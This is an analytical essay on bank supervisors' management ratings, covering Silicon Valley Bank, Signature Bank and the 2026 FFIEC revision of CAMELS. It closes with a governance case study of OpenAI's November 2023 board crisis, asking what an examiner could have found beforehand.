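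Examiners had been writing about the weakness in governance since 2018, but they did not lower the management rating for four years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the parent company) concludes that they could have justified a 3 in May 2021. They stayed at 2 because the bank was doing well financially and its poor risk management had not yet caused losses. Since overall performance is one of the factors in the management rating, good profits can keep the rating higher than it should be.

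A larger and more experienced team took over during 2021, soon reached a harsher view, and considered a downgrade that November. But the previous team had given the bank a 2 only months earlier, and supervisors at several levels decided that they needed more evidence to reverse it. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington agreed to postpone the decision, and the new team examined the bank's governance in early 2022. Staff told the reviewers that in those years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required them to do either.

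The governance examination was thorough. The team found, for example, that several executives had received their usual bonuses despite missing their goal of building a risk-management programme fit for a large bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, only the chief risk officer took a pay cut over risk management. The examination also led supervisors and the bank to conclude that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. After that officer left in April 2022, the post was vacant for about eight months, and a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management. Federal rules require a bank of this size to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors chose not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for a replacement.

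The August 2022 downgrade had little practical effect. A Deficient-1 rating normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement, but supervisors were still circulating a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later. The Fed had also made decisions about the bank while the rating was still a 2. In June 2021, for instance, the Federal Reserve Board approved the bank's merger with Boston Private, which had $10.5 billion in assets. The staff memo recommending approval did not assess whether the bank was ready for large-bank supervision. A rating of 3 that spring would at least have made approval harder.

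Meanwhile, from July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its internal stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August, the 30-day test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which cut the 30-day liquidity requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to check it in a 2023 review. They had also accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall apparently broke a liquidity rule.

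Senior Fed officials had the relevant facts. On 1 December 2022 the bank's supervisors told them in a memo that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. On 14 February 2023 staff used the bank as an example in an information-only briefing to the Board of Governors on the danger from rising interest rates.

The run began 23 days later, on 9 March. Managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion or more on the 10th, which would have brought the two-day total to roughly 85 percent of deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. A supervisor who discovers a weak board on the eve of a run like this has no time to act, so a management rating is useful only if it is right much earlier.

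### Signature Bank's uncorrected findings

Signature lent mainly to property owners and businesses in New York, and from 2018 it also took deposits from cryptocurrency companies. At the end of 2022, 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and about 60 clients held roughly 40 percent of all deposits. The run on Silicon Valley Bank and the closure of Silvergate, another bank with crypto clients, set off withdrawals that Signature could not meet. The FDIC (2023) nonetheless called poor management the root cause of the bank's failure. The FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* put the expected loss to the insurance fund at about $2.4 billion.

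Supervisory recommendations are the FDIC's equivalent of Federal Reserve findings. The next table shows the ratings and the number of recommendations still open at the end of each examination cycle. The last column shows how many days after the end of the examined year the FDIC issued its annual report.

| Year | Assets | Management | Liquidity | Composite | Open recommendations (on liquidity) | Days to report |
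|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $43bn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 80 (3) | 212 |
| 2018 | $47bn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 72 (5) | 212 |
| 2019 | $51bn | 2 | 3 | 2 | 88 (18) | 276 |
| 2020 | $74bn | 2 | 3 | 2 | 61 (15) | 323 |
| 2021 | $118bn | 2 | 3 | 2 | 42 (11) | 347 |

Signature's examiners correctly identified uninsured deposits as a potentially unstable source of funding in every annual report from 2017. In 2019 they also criticised the bank's emergency funding plans, stress tests and internal controls over liquidity, and they repeated these criticisms in each of the next three years. They gave the managers a paper on how uninsured deposits had contributed to the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac in 2008. The managers replied that their bank was different because of its close relationships with clients. When growth in crypto-related deposits breached a 10 percent risk limit in 2021, the bank raised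 the limit to 35 percent of total assets.

Signature's management rating stayed at 2 throughout. The reviewers noticed that the text of the annual reports sometimes contradicted the rating. The 2019 report said the board and managers generally controlled the bank's risks appropriately, but then described "significant weaknesses" in how they managed liquidity. The FDIC concluded that a 3 would have been prudent as early as the second half of 2021. That downgrade would probably have lowered the composite rating to 3 as well and supported an enforcement action. Reg Report's *Review of FDIC handling of failed Signature Bank cites missed opportunities* (2023) noted that an outside firm working for the FDIC's inspector general also found missed opportunities to downgrade management.

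The number of open recommendations at Signature was a misleading measure of how well the bank was run. It fell by more than half between 2019 and 2021, while assets more than doubled and the most important recommendation, on emergency funding plans, remained open. The count also depends on how thoroughly examiners review the bank, and the FDIC cancelled or postponed about 30 percent of the targeted reviews it had planned at Signature for 2017 to 2021 because of staff shortages.

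A second FDIC rating was more useful. Each quarter, the agency's staff rate large banks from A to E on the risk they would pose to the insurance fund if conditions turned bad. An FDIC official said this scale covers risks beyond a bank's current condition, such as rapid growth and concentrated funding. Signature had a C, meaning heightened risk, from 2017 until mid-2022. An analyst at headquarters recommended a D in the second quarter of 2022, but the New York office refused, then gave the D a quarter later. The FDIC had therefore formally recorded that Signature was vulnerable, but this did not change the bank's management rating.

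The FDIC acknowledged its own delays in supervising Signature Bank. Its annual report should generally reach a bank within 150 days of the examination date, but all five reports to Signature took longer. The last one arrived on 13 December 2022, three months before the failure, and described the bank as it had been almost a year earlier. In at least one case, the FDIC's New York office held back the results of a current review until it had released the previous year's report. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the office's positions for examiners of large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC OIG (2023) also found repeated delays.

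Signature was not under any enforcement action when it failed, though the FDIC was considering two. Prompt corrective action did not help because the bank was well capitalized. But Signature's liquidity rating of 3, which it left uncorrected for years, seems to have given the FDIC grounds to act under the law on uncorrected poor ratings, regardless of its management rating. The FDIC probably lacked urgency more than legal power. On 11 March 2023 it lowered the bank's management, liquidity and composite ratings to 5 in one step, and the bank closed the next day.

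### Whether examiners were looking at the right risks

One reading of these histories is that supervisors judged management correctly but failed to act on that judgement. In August 2022, seven months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors rated its management worse than 2 but its capital, loans, earnings, liquidity and market sensitivity all satisfactory. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023) found that examiners had identified various weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank until that month. If this reading is right, supervisors should trust such judgements more and act on them sooner.

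The other reading is that examiners spent their time on process and missed the risks that destroyed the bank. A witness argued this in May 2023, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). The witness compared examination to management consulting and said supervisors should concentrate on core financial risks.

The findings at Silicon Valley Bank support the witness's account. Of the 31 open when the bank failed, 15 concerned technology, data security or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rate risk. Examiners noticed breaches of the bank's interest rate limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised them only as advice or spoken comments. The new team discussed a full examination in 2022 of interest rate risk, the risk that mattered most, but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to make room for work on governance and liquidity.

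The reasons for the August 2022 downgrade also weaken the first reading. Supervisors agreed at the time that the bank's safety did not appear threatened, and still considered its cash buffer sufficient. They gave management a 3 because the bank's risk-management systems were unfit for its size. They were right that the bank had a serious problem, but they had not connected it to the losses building up in its bond portfolio.

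The second reading fits Silicon Valley Bank better than Signature, whose examiners had warned for years about the deposits that left. Even at Silicon Valley Bank, management and financial risk were hard to separate. The board's risk committee was told of the limit breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The bank's risk managers worked alongside the people taking the interest rate risk and did not effectively challenge them. An examiner who asked why the bank had tolerated the breaches for years would have learned about both the bonds and the board. Broad findings that the risk programme was ineffective mostly led the bank to run a compliance project with consultants and gap assessments.

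Supervisory action would have helped most before or during Silicon Valley Bank's growth. A limit on growth in 2020 might have stopped the bank from buying many of its bonds. By August 2022 those bonds had already lost value, so a supervisor could only have pressed the bank to raise capital, find safer funding or sell them at a loss.

### How examiners treated other banks as rates rose

These histories show that examiners can identify a weakness years before a failure and still leave the rating unchanged. But both banks drew attention because they failed, so their cases cannot show how often weak governance leads to failure. Other banks with equally poor boards and as many open findings may have survived. The Federal Reserve cautioned that it is difficult to divide the blame among managers, supervisors, rules and economic conditions from a single event.

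Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, avoided this problem by studying the confidential ratings of all US commercial banks from late 2020 to early 2023. They measured each bank's exposure to rising rates by the maturity of its securities, and tested whether exposed banks were more likely to receive a downgrade. In simplified form, their model is:

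chance of downgrade = β₀ × exposure + β₁ × (exposure × after) + other factors

"After" equals 1 from the second quarter of 2022, when rates had begun to rise, and 0 before that. β₁ therefore measures how much more strongly exposure counted against a bank once rates were rising.

Before the second quarter of 2022, examiners lowered the market-sensitivity rating at about 6 percent of the banks they visited, regardless of the banks' exposure to interest rate risk. From then on, they lowered it at about 16 percent of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8 percent of the least exposed fifth. Liquidity ratings followed a similar pattern. So examiners understood interest rate risk but reacted late. Bond prices had started to fall before the Federal Reserve raised rates, and by the first quarter of 2022 the typical bank already had unrealised losses equal to about 1 percent of its assets.

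Management and composite ratings did not respond to exposure, even after rates rose. Gopalan and Granja take this as a sign that examiners were targeting interest rate risk specifically rather than marking down banks that were weak in general. The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants early warning from the management rating, since managers had chosen to hold those bonds. Some managers may have understood the risk and controlled it well, and so deserved a good rating. But exposure to the main danger of 2022 probably had some connection with the quality of management.

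Examiners were also no more likely to lower the liquidity or market-sensitivity ratings of banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, although some of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large response. They were slow to count losses on securities that banks said they would hold until maturity. Accounting rules let banks leave these losses off their balance sheets and disclose them only in the notes. Examiners began downgrading banks for losses on other securities in the second quarter of 2022, but did not do so for losses on held-to-maturity securities until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

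Banks that received a lower liquidity or market-sensitivity rating later held fewer long-term securities and more cash. Some might have done so anyway, because a bank with an unusually large exposure has reason to reduce it. Gopalan and Granja also estimated that if examiners had applied their mid-2022 standards two quarters earlier, unrealised losses would have been $9.44 billion lower by the end of 2022, or only about 1 percent of the core capital of the additional banks downgraded. To reduce losses substantially, supervisors would have had to force those banks to cut their exposure much further than banks usually did after a downgrade.

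## The 2026 decision to reduce the weight of management

On 19 May 2026 the FFIEC, chaired by Michelle Bowman, proposed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The proposal would reduce management's influence on the composite rating and stop examiners from giving most banks a 3 or worse for management unless weak risk management had created a material financial risk. Bowman, who is also the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thought examiners had concentrated on the wrong things before the 2023 failures. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), which opposes the proposal, quotes her as saying that supervisors "failed to sufficiently identify, understand, and act upon the material risks" at Silicon Valley Bank and other regional banks.

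On 4 December the FFIEC announced a final version. It keeps the basic structure, with management still one of six components, and focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile, which was the main idea of the May proposal. The FFIEC did not say in its announcement which detailed changes had survived, so it is unclear, for example, whether it restored any of the factors it had planned to delete. The May wording is a reasonable guide to the reform, but some of it may have changed after the public comments.

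The FFIEC can only recommend the new system, and each agency must adopt it separately. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, commended the revisions and said his agency expected to issue its own proposal shortly, Newsroom America reported. OCC examiners will keep using the old system in the meantime, so if other agencies adopt the new one sooner, similar banks could temporarily receive grades under different definitions.

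But supervision had already begun to narrow. In August the OCC and FDIC each finalised standards directing examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The CAMELS reform could outlast other recent changes of this kind. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) points out that revising CAMELS takes cooperation between federal and state agencies, which may make the reform harder to reverse.

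### What the FFIEC proposed

The agencies found that composite and component ratings generally moved together from 2000 to 2025, though more closely at some times than at others. Their analysis also suggested that management was the most influential component, which fits the estimate by Agarwal and colleagues that management carried about half the total weight.

The finding does not show that management had too much influence. The 1996 text told examiners to give management special consideration, which might have been justified if it was the most informative component. Agarwal and colleagues provided better evidence against the old weighting when they improved predictions by limiting the weights.

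The proposal would delete the "special consideration" sentence. The Federal Register notice explains that examiners could read the sentence as making the other five components less important. Examiners could still give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank. The 25 percent weight in the deposit insurance formula would not change, because a separate FDIC regulation sets it.

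The FFIEC also proposed to delete four of the twelve factors behind the management rating:

- management depth and succession
- responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisors
- willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs
- the bank's overall performance and risk profile, which the other ratings already cover

The other eight factors would stay in some form, including board oversight, audit, compliance with the law and the influence of a dominant individual. The FFIEC asked commenters how far examiners should consider the last of these. Examiners could add a factor only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and they would have to document the reason. An examiner worried about succession could therefore still raise it in principle, but would have to explain why it was critical at that bank.

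The new threshold for a poor grade is probably the larger change. Under the proposed definition, a 3 means that risk management is less than satisfactory, "resulting in material financial risk to the institution." A bank could also get a 3 for unreliable financial or regulatory reporting, failure to safeguard assets, or significant noncompliance with the law. The definitions of 4 and 5 do not include these alternatives, so lawbreaking that posed no material financial risk could apparently lower the rating to 3 but no further.

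Findings from specialist reviews, such as consumer compliance reviews, would matter less. They would influence the ratings only if they affected the bank's overall financial condition, posed a material financial risk or reflected significant noncompliance.

The composite definitions would change too. The proposed text describes banks with a composite of 4 as having "deficient financial performance." The notice's explanation is slightly looser and implies that a weakness in risk management might support a 4 if it created material financial risk. If examiners followed the definition literally, they could not give a 4 to a bank that was taking large risks at a profit until its results worsened.

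With a higher threshold for a 3, fewer banks would also lose their legal status as "well managed" because of the management rating alone, and supervisors could less often cite an uncorrected management rating as grounds for restrictions.

### The dispute over double counting

The industry's main complaint about the structure of CAMELS is that examiners penalise banks twice for the same problem. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, notes in *Shifting Sands in Supervision* that all the other components already assess the quality of management. Starling Insights' *Should We Redefine the "M" in CAMELS?* (2025) summarises an earlier version of this argument by the institute's chief executive, Greg Baer, and chief economist, Bill Nelson, who wanted regulators to redefine the management rating entirely.

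The insurance formula for small banks shows what double counting can cost. Suppose a bank has a 2 on every component and examiners find that its loan officers have been careless. If they lower only asset quality to 3, the bank's rate rises by:

0.20 × 1.519 ≈ 0.30 basis points

If they lower management to 3 for the same reason, it rises by:

(0.20 + 0.25) × 1.519 ≈ 0.68 basis points

The same weakness now costs more than twice as much, even before any change in the composite rating.

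When bad loans have already lowered a bank's asset quality rating, the case for also lowering its management rating depends on why the loans went bad. If a large local employer closed, the loans may be weak evidence about the managers, and a lower management rating would mostly repeat the asset quality rating. If nobody checked the loan officers' work, the bank may make more bad loans, and lowering both ratings is easier to defend.

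State supervisors used the same overlap to argue for a strong management rating. Susana Soriano, who directs the banking division of the Illinois regulator, called management "a key determinative factor for each of the CAMELS components," according to Banking Dive. Her claim is plausible but doesn't settle the dispute, because if good management shows up in every component, a separate grade is useful only if it adds information the others lack.

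Dahl and Coster's work suggests that the management rating does contain information of its own, since the part of it that the other ratings could not explain helped predict later upgrades and downgrades of those ratings. This counts against the Bank Policy Institute's suggestion that the FFIEC drop the management rating or replace it with a component for material operational risks and internal controls. It also suggests that regulators should try to reduce the overlap with the other ratings, so that the management rating contains more information of its own.

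Parts of the proposal would reduce overlap between the management rating and the other five components. The FFIEC would remove broad language about management's ability to "identify, measure, monitor, and control" risks from those five components and add more specific tests. For liquidity, examiners would look at how effective a bank's practices are for managing its funds, including its emergency funding plans and cash-flow forecasts. The FFIEC would also remove overall performance from the management factors.

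Gould was not satisfied that this solved the problem. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) reports that some early commenters shared his concern that the revised management component could still lead to double counting. For instance, an emergency funding plan could count under liquidity and again as evidence of poor board oversight.

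The new threshold could make the overlap worse. If a 3 for management normally requires material financial risk, examiners who give one will often have already lowered another component rating because of that risk. The FFIEC also asked whether a poor management rating should be rare, and require extra justification, when every other component is satisfactory. Such a rule would discourage examiners from using the management rating in the cases where it adds the most information to the other five.

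### Subjectivity and the missing factors

The Bank Policy Institute also complains that examiners use a "runaway" management rating to enforce their own preferences. It argues that a bank that ignores examiners' instructions on how to run its business may receive an unsatisfactory grade regardless of its financial strength. This concern is reasonable, given the differences between examiners that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Banks have good reason to want clear criteria because a subjective grade can block a merger.

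But the FFIEC proposed to delete responsiveness and succession because it did not consider them among the most material aspects of risk management, not because they were the most subjective factors. Both are easier to check in a bank's records than a chief executive's dominance over the board, which the FFIEC proposed to keep.

Management weaknesses seem to have been material in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months without a chief risk officer while its liquidity deteriorated. Signature went years without fixing the problems examiners had found in its emergency funding plans. Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, reports a related worry that the reform could leave banks less able to respond to unexpected events such as a technology problem or the sudden departure of a chief executive.

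*Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026) argues that weak governance and controls are well-established signs of serious trouble and that the proposal would produce artificially high ratings. Rossi would add a separate risk-management component, R, making the system "CARMELS." Examiners could base the R rating on the number and severity of supervisory findings, the qualifications of the board's risk committee, turnover among risk staff, and investment in risk management. The FDIC could then use that rating to price deposit insurance.

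His examples include Washington Mutual and Citi in the 2008 crisis, as well as the official reviews of the 2023 failures. They show that weak risk management often accompanies a disaster, but not how often banks with the same weakness avoid one. The factors he wants to keep were in force in 2021, when both banks that later failed had a 2 for management. Keeping those factors would preserve useful evidence but would not make examiners act on it.

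Some of Rossi's measures would also need careful design. Signature's count of open recommendations fell by half while the bank became more dangerous, so a measure based on the number of findings could have improved its rating. The severity of the findings and how long they had remained open would probably have been more informative. Evidence from Silicon Valley Bank suggests that turnover among senior risk staff is a more promising measure, though turnover could also rise because a bank was replacing weak staff.

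*In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) recommends that regulators work with banks and others on evidence protocols, analytical frameworks and illustrative metrics for judging management. Published standards of this kind could reduce differences between examiners' judgments without requiring examiners to wait for financial damage.

American Banker's *When it comes to CAMELS, M should stand for modernization* takes a similar position. It describes management assessment as a "regulatory black box" but calls abolishing the grade a mistake. It cautiously supports the HUMPS Act, a bill that would require objective standards for every component and eliminate or reform the management rating.

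Better measurement seems to address subjectivity more directly than the material-risk threshold does, but banks can learn to satisfy a metric without fixing the underlying problem. Silicon Valley Bank did something like this when it brought its interest rate risk back within its limits by assuming that deposits would last longer. Examiners would therefore still have to judge whether a good score was genuine.

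### What counts as material financial risk

The FFIEC did not define "material financial risk" in the proposal. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that the ambiguity would cause problems, according to *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026). The proposal drew about 80 comments, and Banking Dive reports that they overwhelmingly asked for more detail on the term. The North Carolina Bankers Association feared that examination teams would apply the standard inconsistently, and California's regulator called the missing definition "a glaring omission."

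Community banks had a particular reason to worry because a loss that is material to a small lender may be trivial to a large one. The Independent Community Bankers of America suggested the phrase "material safety and soundness concern" instead. That wording is more flexible but would restore some of the discretion that the reform was meant to reduce. The American Bankers Association also wanted a definition of "significant non-compliance." ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports that the association supported the general direction of the reform but asked for more objective and predictable ratings.

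The missing definition also matters for early warning. A bank can face a material risk while it is still profitable, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2021 with its long-term bonds and uninsured deposits. If examiners count such a risk as material before it causes losses, the threshold could help them by leading them to connect a weak risk committee with the bond portfolio, which they failed to do at the time. That is the most favourable reading of Bowman's argument. The emphasis on material risk could also free some of the time they spent on findings about technology and suppliers.

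If examiners wait for damage to appear in the accounts, the reform will make the management rating slower to reflect problems. Morgan Lewis found that one of the more substantive criticisms in the early comments was that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could displace forward-looking judgement. Sean Vanatta, a historian of bank supervision at the University of Glasgow, similarly wrote in comments quoted by Banking Dive that supervision has been most valuable when it acts on "emerging, ambiguous, and not-yet-material risks."

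When supervisors downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022, they did not think its safety was under threat. Under the proposed wording, they would probably have had to leave its management rating at 2 unless they found another ground, such as significant noncompliance, so a downgrade that was already late might have come even later. A different outcome would have required them to recognise the interest rate risk sooner, and a new definition cannot guarantee that.

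Signature is an easier case for the reform's supporters. Its examiners could have used the liquidity rating of 3 and their repeated criticisms to argue that weak risk management had created a material financial risk. The proposed threshold would therefore not necessarily have prevented them from rating management 3.

FDIC chairman Travis Hill says in *Statement Chairman Travis Hill Proposal Revise CAMELS Rating System* that the ratings should focus more on fundamental financial risks than on a bank's process for managing them, though internal controls would remain relevant. This is sensible for paperwork that has little connection with losses, but it is less helpful for controls that prevent a bank from taking a bad risk, because the financial risk may appear only after the controls have been weak for years.

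The FFIEC acknowledged part of this problem in its notice. It said that banks might neglect risk management if it no longer affected their ratings, and that this could delay repairs until problems became expensive. It thought it possible but unlikely that the ratings would become less informative, and it expected the costs to be modest.

The notice also cites Correia and colleagues as evidence that existing ratings have predicted failure better than balance-sheet measures alone. That was true when predicting failure one year ahead, but financial measures did better over longer periods. Their results therefore support paying more attention to financial risks such as rapid loan growth, but not waiting until those risks damage a bank's performance.

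The evidence is stronger for reducing the management rating's weight than for raising the threshold for a 3. Regulators could have reduced the weight without raising the threshold by telling examiners to base the composite more evenly on all six components, while still letting them give a poor management rating early. A bank could then have a 3 for management and a composite of 2, which both the old text and the May proposal allow.

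### Why more large banks now count as well managed

The Federal Reserve had already relaxed a similar test for large banking groups, which it grades on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A group used to lose its well-managed status if it received a single Deficient-1. In November 2025 the Fed changed the rule, effective 16 January 2026. To count as well managed, a group now needs at least two satisfactory grades and can have one Deficient-1, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers*. The Fed still presumes that it will take formal enforcement action against groups with the lowest grade, Deficient-2.

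The Fed's next supervision report classed roughly 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Some banks may have improved, but the rule change would have raised the share even if none had.

In a hypothetical set of ten banking groups, four have satisfactory grades throughout, four have one Deficient-1 grade each, and two have two each. With these same grades, four of the ten count as well managed under the old test and eight under the new one.

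Silicon Valley Bank's parent company shows what the new test can miss. In August 2022 the parent had a Deficient-1 rating for governance, while the bank's capital and liquidity ratings were satisfactory. If the parent's capital and liquidity ratings were also satisfactory, it would have passed the new test seven months before the bank failed. The bank's management and composite ratings, both 3, would still have caused legal difficulties.

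A fairer comparison would apply the new test to the grades from 2024, or compare the number of groups with a Deficient-1 for governance in each year. That number could fall because governance improved or because examiners became more lenient. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners' strictness varies over time, and supervisors told to concentrate on material financial risks may give fewer poor grades for governance.

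Any agency that adopts the CAMELS revisions will face the same difficulty, because banks may move from a 3 to a 2 when the definition changes. The FFIEC discussed the costs and benefits of its May proposal only qualitatively. Before the 1996 revision, examiners tested the new version against the old one. The agencies could measure how much of any later improvement in ratings came from the new wording if they again graded some banks under both versions.

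## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon lost their seats. No examiner was inside OpenAI at the time, so nobody had graded its management. The public record consists mainly of the company's statements, a summary of a law firm's review, and testimony from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor.

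### A nonprofit board in charge of a commercial company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial arm to raise capital but left the nonprofit's board in control of the whole organisation. Microsoft, a major investor, held a minority stake and had no board seat. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Sam Altman's dismissal. This arrangement was meant to let them put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

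The board had six members that November. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

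Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. With nine directors, the four who removed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. 97.9 WEVE reported, based on Sutskever's testimony, that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said in a deposition that it had not seemed feasible until the balance of the board changed.

### The dismissal and the reinstatement

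The board told Altman of its decision to remove him minutes before it took effect on Friday 17 November. In its public statement, the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day.

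Over the weekend the directors talked to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea and that the talks were very short. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had just offered to set up a research group under Altman, so they had somewhere to go. Sutskever also signed, and said at trial that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Particle News reported that Murati also backed Altman's return because she thought the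 company might fall apart.

The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined, with Taylor as chair. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had also lost his seat by the time OpenAI formally confirmed the new arrangement on 29 November. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation.

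The staff letter is hard to use as evidence about Altman. About 97 percent of employees signed it, and they knew the company far better than outsiders did. But a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was at risk, and Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Most employees had probably not seen the evidence the board relied on.

### What the law firm concluded

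Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

OpenAI's summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor added that the directors had acted in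 good faith.

WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its reasons, which means that the directors were honest about why they acted. The summary leaves open whether Altman had been candid with them. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but it accepted that the directors had acted within their discretion. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to.

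Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the same deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in the deal's success. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

### What directors and executives said later

Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024, saying that Altman had not told the board about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Fortune (2024) also reported her saying that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The board was already discussing whether to dismiss him. Sutskever testified that he had thought it close to obviously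 inappropriate for a director to publish the paper, and that at one point he had supported removing Toner from the board.

Musk's lawsuit, first filed in 2024, went to trial in April 2026 and produced more sworn testimony about the crisis. The Daily Journal reported that Toner testified the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different version, in which she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman and Brockman were directors, so the complaint must be that the company had not told the outside directors.

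Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. But she also called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" (TechYes, 2026, *Openai musk v altman mira murati*).

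The testimony seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not motivate the dismissal, though both could be right. Some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety reviews, but the directors may not have thought any particular model was dangerous. A release of GPT-4 in India before its safety review was another red flag for the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

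Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three independent directors at their request. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer at Sutskever's October 2025 deposition showed that he had done little to check some of his claims. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people he named, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the model in Murati's account, had gone through the safety board after all. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was. He also said the board's process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

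Altman denied the accusations. When Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so", DW reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of 2023 was true.

The witnesses also had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever now run other AI companies. But Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, which makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

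### What an examiner could have found beforehand

Almost none of this was public before the dismissal. Outsiders could see that three directors had left without being replaced. Different executives and directors knew different parts of the rest, and the independent directors learned some of it only in the autumn of 2023. The table lists what insiders knew, or later said they knew, and what a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could have requested.

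| Matter | Who knew before 17 November | What a supervisor could have requested |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch without notice to outside directors | Executives; outside directors after the launch | Board minutes, and any rule on which launches needed notice |
| GPT-4's release in India before safety review | Staff involved; the board by the time it acted | Release dates and the safety board's approvals |
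| Altman's alleged claim that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Murati and Kwon; Sutskever secondhand | Legal advice and messages about that model |
| Ownership of the startup fund | Altman; the outside directors later, by Toner's account | A register of executives' outside interests |
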